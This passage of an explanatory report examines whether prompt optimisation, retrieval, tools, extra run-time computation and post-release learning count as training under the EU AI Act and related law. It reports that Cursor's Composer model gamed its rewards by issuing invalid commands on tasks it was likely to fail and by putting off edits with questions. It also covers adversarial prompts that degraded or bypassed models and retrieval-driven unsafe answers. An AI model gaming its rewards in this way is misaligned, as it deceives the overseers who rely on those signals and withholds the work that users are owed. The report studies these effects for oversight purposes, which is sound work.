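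How well in-context learning qualifies is an empirical question. De Wynter tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine artificial tasks, such as checking a route through a maze or deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros. Each model made 1.89 million test predictions. Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. With that many examples, replacing the written instructions with random words made little difference to accuracy.

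The models did worse as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially when prompted to reason step by step. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 per cent, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one. The study left out reasoning models, which might well do better on such puzzles.

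Robustness would be a strange legal test for whether a model was trained, because fine-tuned models have been trained and still fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the celebrity experiment showed.

### Optimising text instead of weights

A developer can save a prompt and reuse it in every conversation. Software can also write the prompt by testing many versions and keeping those that score best. These methods adjust text to raise a score, much as reinforcement learning adjusts weights.

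*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the better-known methods. GEPA runs the system on a small batch of problems and records its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate set of problems. Further revisions start from prompts that are the best in the pool on at least one problem, so a prompt that solves an unusual problem can still be built on even if its average score is mediocre.

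The team compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the average of its group. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, while GEPA did not change the model's weights.

| Test | Original prompt and weights | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
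| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average score | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| Average number of attempts | none | 24,000 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tests with about a sixth as many attempts, but GRPO was clearly ahead on competition maths. Results were similar when GRPO used full fine-tuning. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap there.

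The saving in computation is larger than the number of attempts suggests, because GEPA needs no backward passes. If an attempt averages 1,000 tokens, and training an adapter takes about 4 operations per parameter and token on top of the 2 for generating the text, then

> GRPO: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (24,000 × 1,000) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
>
> GEPA: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3,936 × 1,000) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

That is about 18 times less, not counting the computation for rewriting the prompts. But a long prompt uses computation every time the model reads it. An extra 1,000 tokens adds 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per request, which would use up the saving after roughly 70,000 requests. Software can reduce this added computation by storing its work on text that never changes. Efficiency claims in this field deserve some care. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues found that many studies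 of systems that save reusable tools without fine-tuning leave out how much more computation their method uses than the baseline.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) stays even closer to reinforcement learning. As in GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem. It then compares them in words and writes down what the better attempts did right, whereas GRPO would turn the same comparison into a gradient update. The notes go into the context for the next round, and the process repeats many times.

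*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds up a context by repeatedly attempting tasks, reflecting on the results and editing the accumulated advice. A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also revises the procedure for building the context. It achieved higher training accuracy than Agentic Context Engineering with 4.8 times fewer attempts and in less than a thirteenth of the time. The contexts it produced ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

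### Whether a saved prompt is a trained artefact

An optimised prompt changes the system's behaviour for as long as the developer uses it. Optimising a prompt therefore fits both meanings of "learn", except that the lasting change is in a text file rather than in the model.

The best reason not to count prompt optimisation as training is that the weights stay the same. That is enough to rule it out under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, and none of GEPA's computation contributes directly to parameter updates in the European Commission's sense. The optimised prompt is also separate from the model in a way that an adapter is not. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3-8B, its average score rose by 9 points, whereas an adapter trained for Qwen3-8B would have been useless on GPT-4.1 Mini.

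Being easy to remove is a weaker reason, because the same is true of a separate LoRA adapter.

Being readable also matters less than it seems to. A person can usefully read an optimised prompt, unlike a table of weights or a soft prompt. But 86,000 tokens of English is about the length of a novel, and even a short prompt can have effects that a reader would miss. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths. One of these prompts added a few true but irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model began ending its answers with the placeholder from the instructions instead of the number. A reviewer might have found the prompt odd but is unlikely to have predicted the drop in accuracy.

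The argument that the prompt was trained rests on how the developer made it. GEPA has a training set and a score to maximise, and it makes a long series of updates, keeping each one only if the score improves. Its formal description groups a system's prompts and weights together as its "learnable parameters". Article 3(29) of the AI Act refers to fitting the learnable parameters of an AI system, so a lawyer could argue that the examples GEPA used were training data. That would be a stretch, since engineers use "parameters" loosely for anything an optimiser adjusts, and "fitting" more naturally describes numbers. California's AB 2013 is easier to apply because it counts testing and validation as training, and GEPA does both throughout. A developer who used GEPA before release would probably have to include those examples in the public data summary.

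But people also do this by hand. Somebody who rewrites a chatbot's instructions, tests each version on twenty questions and keeps the best one also has data, an objective and repeated updates. A definition based on those features would cover a large share of companies that run chatbots, unless it required the search to be automatic.

Automation changes the risk. A person revising a prompt will usually notice if the score rises for a silly reason. A program that tries thousands of variations against a flawed score may well find a prompt that exploits the flaw, much as reinforcement learning does with a badly designed reward. An optimised prompt is therefore best described as a trained part of a system built on an untouched model. A regulator could learn what the prompt was selected to do from a record of the examples and the scoring rule, but would learn very little from the amount of computation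 used.

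## Retrieval, tools and extra computation at run time

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model different text for each question, whereas an optimised prompt stays the same across requests. Other methods let a model operate software or spend longer on an answer. All of these work at run time, while the model is answering, and can greatly change what it does without any gradient updates.

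### How retrieval works

To set up a RAG system, a company first builds an index: software cuts its documents into passages and stores them in a searchable form. When a question arrives, a search component called the retriever scores the passages and picks the best few. The software inserts these into the context, and the language model generates an answer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the last step roughly as

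> answer = G(instruction + documents + question)

where G is the language model. Without retrieval, the documents drop out and the instruction is different. G itself is the same in both cases, unless the company also fine-tunes it to make better use of documents.

The retriever may or may not involve training. BM25, a standard method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A "dense" retriever is a neural network that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compares them. Suppose the question becomes (1, 2), passage A becomes (3, 0) and passage B becomes (1, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives

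> passage A: (1 × 3) + (2 × 0) = 3
>
> passage B: (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5

so the retriever picks B. Training adjusts the retriever's weights until the right passages tend to score highest.

A company that fine-tunes a dense retriever on its employees' past questions has trained part of its AI system. Those questions are training data under the AI Act, because the Act's definition covers whole systems. But the fine-tuning adds nothing to the language model's training compute, because it updates a different network.

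### An out-of-date manual

Hacker and Holweg's example of a factory assistant that repeats an obsolete instruction shows where such a system can fail. Suppose the old manual tells technicians to open a pump once its gauge reads zero, but the manufacturer has since changed the valves, and pressure can now remain even when the gauge reads zero. When a technician asks how to open the pump, the retriever finds the relevant page of the old manual and the model summarises it accurately. The advice could kill somebody even though every component has worked as designed.

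The factory has to make the correction by adding the new manual, deleting the old passages so that the retriever cannot return them, and putting somebody in charge of updating the store when equipment changes. Training the language model on the new manual might not help, since the system would still give it the old page with an instruction to rely on that page. The model's developer probably has no access to the store and does not know which pumps the factory owns.

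Hacker and Holweg also attribute the fault to the system rather than the model. They think the organisation that built the RAG system would clearly be liable in tort, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. Treating it as a model provider as well would achieve little, because the evaluations the AI Act requires for systemic-risk models would often check answers against the document store, and an answer that matched an obsolete manual would pass. They would reserve provider status for organisations that build RAG systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as one used in responding to a biochemical attack.

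That seems right for the pump, although a court awards compensation only after somebody is hurt. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply earlier, but only to uses the Act lists as high-risk.

Lawyers call the factory's manuals "grounding data". Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment* (2026) explains that a trained model generally keeps working if its training data disappears, whereas a RAG system needs continuous access to its grounding data. An inspector who approves the factory's assistant in January therefore learns little about how it will answer in June, when the store may hold different documents. The same dependence makes errors easier to fix, because deleting a passage from the store stops it from shaping later answers. Removing one document's influence from a model's weights is much harder.

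### Safety with and without retrieval

An and colleagues tested whether retrieval could make a model less safe even when the documents were harmless. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs that BM25 had picked from more than 20 million in English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. These are results for six of the models:

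| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval (%) | With safe documents (%) | With unsafe documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents made matters much worse, but they were rare. In 94.7 per cent of cases, the five paragraphs contained no harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers was therefore

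> (0.947 × 7.9%) + (0.053 × 31.5%) ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

and more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. Gemma's low rate is misleading. It also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions in a separate test, apparently because it was bad at using documents at all.

Some models put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in which models learn to refuse. The comparison changed both the instruction and the documents, so the change of instruction might explain part of the effect.

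Retrieval also made one kind of attack less effective. Adversarial prompts that got past a model's refusals without retrieval failed once the system added documents. Testing the model alone can therefore make a RAG system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

More recent work partly disputes the finding about safe documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents instead of using a retriever. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents.

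All five models gave harmful answers most often when the context contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4 per cent of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3 per cent with the answer supplied. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 15.9 and 82.9 per cent. Documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer had little effect on most models. Three models' rates of harmful answers were roughly the same as without documents or lower, Phi-4's was slightly higher, and only Qwen's was clearly higher. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. With on-topic documents, its response noted that they did not contain the answer but still listed steps.

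Every model behaved most safely when given random documents, partly because the models responded that they lacked the information. Length alone therefore does not seem to be the problem.

The two studies may differ because they define harmless documents differently. An and colleagues counted a set as safe unless two judging models both flagged a paragraph in it, so some "safe" paragraphs could still have held useful pieces of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the article that contained the answer. They also used different models, none above 14 billion parameters. They ran the test once, with automated judges that agreed only moderately with one another.

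The studies agree that safety test results for a model without retrieval do not apply to the same model with retrieval, and this is the finding that matters most for oversight. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe when given relevant documents.

### Tools and agents

Retrieval only supplies text, but other tools let a model act. The model writes a request, such as a database query or a command to send an email, in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and writes its next request. Developers call the software that manages this cycle a scaffold. An AI agent repeats the cycle many times in pursuit of a goal.

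If the factory connected its assistant to the pump controls, a mistake in the manual could open a valve without any technician there to doubt it. Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, completes 20 steps correctly only 36 per cent of the time:

> 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Tools can improve those odds, for instance by letting the agent run its own code and fix what fails. The same weights can therefore perform very differently under different scaffolds.

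Models often need some training to use tools well. Toolformer, an early example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the computation used for pretraining. Once a model has learned to use tools in general, a company can connect more of them without changing any weights.

### Compute-equivalent gain

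Toolformer beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this measure the compute-equivalent gain:

> gain = training compute that an unaided model would need for the same score ÷ training compute actually used

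They estimated it for a range of additions from other researchers' published results. The costs in the table are for computation only.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original) | Run-time cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Retrieving text similar to the current passage | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
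| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |

The figures come from models that are now very old, and each applies only to particular tests. A calculator helps a lot with arithmetic but not with history, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with most tasks. Multiplying the gains together is also unsafe, because nobody had measured how most of them combine. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the overall pattern was informative.

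This pattern is a problem for a compute threshold. An addition with a gain of 5 lets a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on the relevant tests, but the compute counted toward its legal total hardly changes. Many people could make such additions cheaply, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of capability thought to be dangerous.

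Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts the gain for early reasoning models at around tenfold. OpenAI's o1 scored as well on hard science questions as GPT-4o would have with about nine times its pretraining compute, although reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the total training compute. The uncertainty is large. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100 times, and they assume that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

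Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could roughly separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer answers. Each contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, a tenfold total gain means a factor of about 3 from each. A regulator who counted all the training would still miss about half of the improvement on this multiplicative scale.

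### Longer answers and compute thresholds

A model with 500 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens of working uses

> 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP

A hundred million answers of that length would take 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but none of it would be training compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in run-time computation is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer,

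> 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

which is equivalent to training with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. The model would be below every current threshold for advanced models but would perform like one well above them.

Epoch AI's estimate provides a rough check on Ord's rule. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which would be worth a factor of 5 to 8 under the rule. The measured factor was about 3. Both figures are uncertain, so the gap is only weak evidence against the rule.

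Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation. Laboratories were raising that limit quickly when he wrote, and OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Extra computation helps most on tasks where somebody can check the answer, such as maths and programming. Epoch AI found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined.

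The computation needed at run time also limits the danger. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same hardware can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This slows the spread of a powerful system through the economy, but it does less to limit misuse, since an attacker may need only a few very good answers.

Ord objects to fixing the threshold by adding run-time computation to it. The present rules identify dangerous models, he argues, whereas the revised threshold would depend on how somebody used the model. A developer can't know at release how much run-time computation every customer will use. Ord instead suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This threshold would still apply to the model rather than its use, but because reasoning training is now routine, it would come close to lowering the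 threshold for everyone.

Developers can also train a model on the results of run-time computation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a network to guide a search through thousands of possible moves, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process. A laboratory could do the same with a language model, letting it reason at length and then training it to reach the same answers quickly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if each round starts from the previous model's weights, the computation that produced those weights counts toward the training total. If each round trains a new student model from scratch, the exclusion for distillation teachers removes the earlier models' training from the total.

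Few writers now defend training compute as a complete test. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to oversee models at run time, reports an emerging view that training-compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening but need to be supplemented by run-time rules. It also finds that the people designing such rules and the people building the monitoring technology mostly ignore each other's work.

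### Tools and autonomy under the AI Act

Retrieval, a new tool and a longer answer do not change the model's weights, so they add nothing to a count based on parameter updates. The Commission's wider count covers computation that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and a lawyer might argue that this includes run-time computation. That argument would probably fail, because the count measures computation used to train the model, and recital 111 refers to activities before deployment.

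Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The list also covers how many businesses and people use the model and how well it adapts to new tasks, which would include learning from examples in a prompt.

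The Commission goes further in its answers to common questions on the AI Act Service Desk, where it says a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a designation. A model far below 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore face the heaviest duties partly because of what it can do with tools. Its provider would then have to consider autonomous and agentic use when managing the model's risks. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary on the same page.

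Developers must report a model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, but they have no similar duty when a smaller model gains a powerful tool. Designation is in this respect a weaker safeguard than the threshold, because it depends on someone noticing the new tool and the Commission deciding to act. Whether a new tool also calls for a fresh safety assessment is a separate question.

The annex is also unclear about whose tools count. If a developer sells a model with web search and a code runner built in, those are plainly tools the model has access to. If a bank connects the same model to its payment system, the access exists only inside the bank's product. Either way, designation would put the duties on the model's provider, who may not know about the payment system, and not on the bank.

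## Models that keep learning after release

Retrieval and tools leave a model's weights unchanged. Other methods change the weights, or stored numbers that work much like weights, while people are using the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on updating models during deployment. According to the survey, a range of update speeds is replacing the old division between training a model and running it.

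### Weights that change during a conversation

Test-time training updates a small share of a model's weights, called fast weights, on the text the model is processing, while the other weights stay fixed. In the version *Select-TTT* (2026) describes, each token supplies a key and a value, and one gradient step adjusts the fast weights to map the key to the value more accurately.

Take a single fast weight that starts at 0, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.2. The context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4):

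> after the first pair: 0 − 0.2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = 0.4
>
> after the second pair: 0.4 − 0.2 × (0.8 − 4) × 2 = 1.68

An input of 3 now gives about 5, and the layer doesn't have to process the pairs again. The hardware computes and stores the changed weights, so one argument against treating in-context learning as training, that the hardware never computes the changed weights, does not apply here.

The distinction is still partly a matter of naming. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites proofs that this kind of test-time training is a form of linear attention, the simplified layer that can imitate a gradient step. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) groups fast weights with other kinds of running memory that change with the input. Engineers might call the stored 1.68 either a weight or a memory, so a law that depended on the word "weights" could treat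 the same calculation in two ways.

Early versions needed special layers and expensive pretraining from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead used a matrix that ordinary language models already contain, so developers could add the method to an existing model. The model still needed tens of billions of tokens of further training to learn to benefit from its own updates.

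*Titans* (2025) builds such a memory into the architecture. Attention handles recent text, while a separate network stores older material in its own parameters and updates them more when the text is surprising. The design scaled to contexts of more than 2 million tokens, although *Titans Revisited* (2025) points out that the results were hard to reproduce because of missing code and vague design choices. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to several levels of memory that update at different speeds, so no single moment separates training from use in such a model.

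### Models that write their own training data

Fast weights usually last only as long as the text that produced them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a system that makes lasting changes. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage. Software then fine-tunes the model on that list through a LoRA adapter. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that most improve the updated model's answers.

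The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about passages it could no longer see:

| Training material | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| SEAL | 47.0 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so most of the gain came from text the model wrote for itself. People still decided what counted as success, because every passage came with questions and reference answers.

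When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined. Training with their method is also slow, because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

### Adapters and caches made from documents

A hypernetwork is a network that produces weights for another network. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025) uses one to turn a description of a task into an adapter. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) do the same with whole documents. They train the hypernetwork on many documents, until a model with the generated adapter answers much as it would with the document in its context. After that, producing an adapter for a new document takes only a forward pass.

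Doc-to-LoRA produced an adapter in under a second. On a reading test, a 2-billion-parameter model with the adapter achieved 82.5 per cent of the score it achieved with the passage in its prompt. Putting a 128,000-token text in the prompt took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with less than 50 megabytes for using an adapter.

*Internalizer* (2026) extends the method to a much larger model, generating adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Given the correct preceding text, the model predicted 84.9 per cent of the tokens in unseen documents with the adapter loaded, about 22 percentage points more than without it. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly from a supervisor's comments.

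When a transformer reads a document, it saves intermediate results for every token in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces this large cache with a small, trained one. The model first writes questions and answers about the document. Gradient updates on this text then adjust the small cache until the model's predictions match those it makes with the document in its context. The model's weights stay frozen, and the trained cache is essentially a soft prompt applied at every layer.

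On tests with long documents, these caches matched the quality of ordinary in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory. Making one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

### Products that learn from their users

The most familiar kind of personalisation relies on stored details about the user. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores facts about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code records their preferences and feedback. Neither product needs to update the model's weights to do this.

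Cursor, which makes programming software, does update weights, but for all its users together. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards. It collects billions of tokens, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

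Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second behavior by monitoring the live product and changed the reward. A safety assessment of the original release could not have found either behavior.

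Training separate weights for each customer is at an earlier stage. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe training adapters for individual teams on those teams' documents and conversations. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram was still developing its products with Notion and the legal software company Harvey in August 2026, and its work with Microsoft 365 was a pilot. Personal AI, a smaller company, offers each user a continually trained model, according to Weights & Biases' promotional article *How Personal AI Utilizes W&B to Empower Individuals With Personal Language Models*.

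### One handbook, four routes

Suppose a company wants its assistant to know a 100,000-token staff handbook. It can place the text in the context, train a cache, generate an adapter or fine-tune the model's own weights. Suppose also that the assistant gives exactly the same answers in all four cases. Under most of the definitions already described, the legal answer still varies:

| Definition | Text in context | Trained cache | Generated adapter | Fine-tuned weights |
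|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determining parameters from training data (ISO/IEC) | No | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |
| Fitting learnable parameters (Article 3(29)) | No | Yes, for the system | Doubtful | Yes |
| Data used to train (AB 2013) | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Raising capability before deployment (recital 111) | Probably not | Yes, if meant to add capability | Yes, if meant to add capability | Yes, if meant to add capability |
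| "Fine-tuning" (SB 1047) | No | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
| "Post-training modification" (SB 1047) | If capability changes | If capability changes | If capability changes | If capability changes |

The generated adapter is the hardest case to classify. "Fitting" describes it poorly, because all the gradient updates took place earlier, on other documents, and nothing compares the model's answers about this handbook with correct ones. But an algorithm does determine the adapter's numbers from the handbook, which is close to the ISO/IEC wording. A hypernetwork and an ordinary fine-tuning run could in principle produce identical files, so only a record of how the company made the file would show whether Article 3(29) applied.

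Computation gives yet another ranking. For a model with 8 billion parameters, rough figures are

> reading the text once: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP
>
> generating an adapter: the same, plus the hypernetwork's own work
>
> fine-tuning on 10 million tokens written from the handbook: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
>
> training a cache: up to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The last figure assumes that eight chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for half an hour, which is faster than they would run in practice. Even at a tenth of that speed, the cache would take more computation than the fine-tuning, although it changes none of the model's weights.

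### Differences that could matter

The four routes would still differ for a regulator even if they produced the same answers, because anyone can read the handbook as text, whereas a cache or an adapter is a table of numbers. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) shows one way to examine what a generated adapter contains, which is to load it and question the model without the document. This could help an inspector, but it could also help someone who stole the adapter recover parts of a confidential document.

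The company can correct the text by deleting a sentence, and it can replace a cache or a separate adapter, but to undo fine-tuning it needs a saved copy of the original weights. Undoing one update in a long series is harder. If April's training started from the weights that March's training produced, the company can't simply remove March's changes and keep April's.

A trained cache, like an adapter, is of little use without its base model, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of a fully fine-tuned model can run it and pass it on.

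Auditors who compare the model's answers with and without the added file would need to ask about more than the handbook. Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored documents in LoRA adapters. As these adapters grew, accuracy on an unrelated test of general knowledge fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent, while with trained caches it fell only to 54.3. Yang, Kang and colleagues found in *Latent Merger* (2026) that generated adapters concentrate their changes in fewer directions than fine-tuned ones and resemble one another more across documents. A tool designed to find suspicious patterns in fine-tuned adapters might therefore misjudge generated ones.

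One reason to treat text differently from the other three is that people can read it, and one reason to single out fine-tuned weights is that changes to them are hard to reverse or contain. Neither reason explains why a trained cache should count as training while a generated adapter might not.

### Whose training, and how much

A programmer who rejects one of Composer's edits helps to change its weights, but it would be odd to say that the programmer trained it. Cursor chooses the reward, runs the update and decides whether to release the result. The European Commission has suggested that control over the weights may matter in remote fine-tuning, which also supports treating Cursor as the trainer.

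Other arrangements divide that control between the company that trains the model and the customer that uses it. Experiential Labs builds simulated tasks from a customer's ordinary AI traffic and trains a smaller model on them. The customer owns the weights and can run the model anywhere.

The trainer is harder to identify when test-time training runs on a user's own laptop, because the user supplies the text and the hardware, and the developer may never learn that an update took place. Yet calling the user the trainer would cover anyone who pasted a document into such a model. For temporary updates, it makes more sense to treat the developer as the trainer, since the developer designed the rule for changing the weights. A user who saves the altered weights and distributes them is doing something much closer to fine-tuning.

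Counting the computation raises a similar problem. Suppose ten million people each have their own adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, and each adapter trains on 50,000 tokens a day:

> one person, one year: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁴ × 365) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
>
> everyone, one year: ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second total is close to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only because the product has many users. No single model has received more than 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of extra training.

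Shared weights are different. If a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 billion tokens every five hours, then

> one update: 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP
>
> one year of updates: 1,752 × (1.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each update uses very little compute relative to the threshold, but a year of updates to one model adds up to a fifth of it. A workable rule would add up all the updates that led to each set of weights. The count for temporary fast weights would then restart from zero with each conversation. For a single shared model, the European Commission's practice of counting compute over a model's whole life works better than recital 111's phrase "prior to deployment".

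It is also unclear whether to count the computation the company used to generate answers in users' conversations, about 2 operations per parameter per token. The company generated those answers to serve its customers, but if they later become training data, counting that computation would raise the total by a third.

### "Adaptiveness after deployment"

Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input may produce a different result. The word "may" makes this capacity optional, so a chatbot that never changes after release can still be an AI system.

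The phrase therefore creates no duty by itself, but Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later behaviour.

The ISO/IEC definition of continuous learning is narrower because it requires training during operation. A SEAL-style model that kept updating itself in service would meet both descriptions. Cursor's Composer is harder to classify. Each released version has fixed weights and the learning happens between versions, but customers use a service whose behaviour changes several times a day.

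Persistent text memory is not continuous learning in the ISO/IEC sense, because no parameters change. Whether it is adaptiveness depends on what counts as the input. After an assistant has taken notes on a user for a month, it may answer the same question differently. The notes could be treated as a change in the model's input, but the Act's definition concerns the system, and the notes are stored inside it. Notes that the assistant writes and uses on its own therefore probably count as adaptiveness, while a preference that the user types into a settings page probably does not, because the system did not learn it on its own.

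## When whoever modifies a model becomes responsible for it

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission determines this with the one-third rule, which sets a threshold so high that almost no fine-tuning reaches it.

### The legal basis

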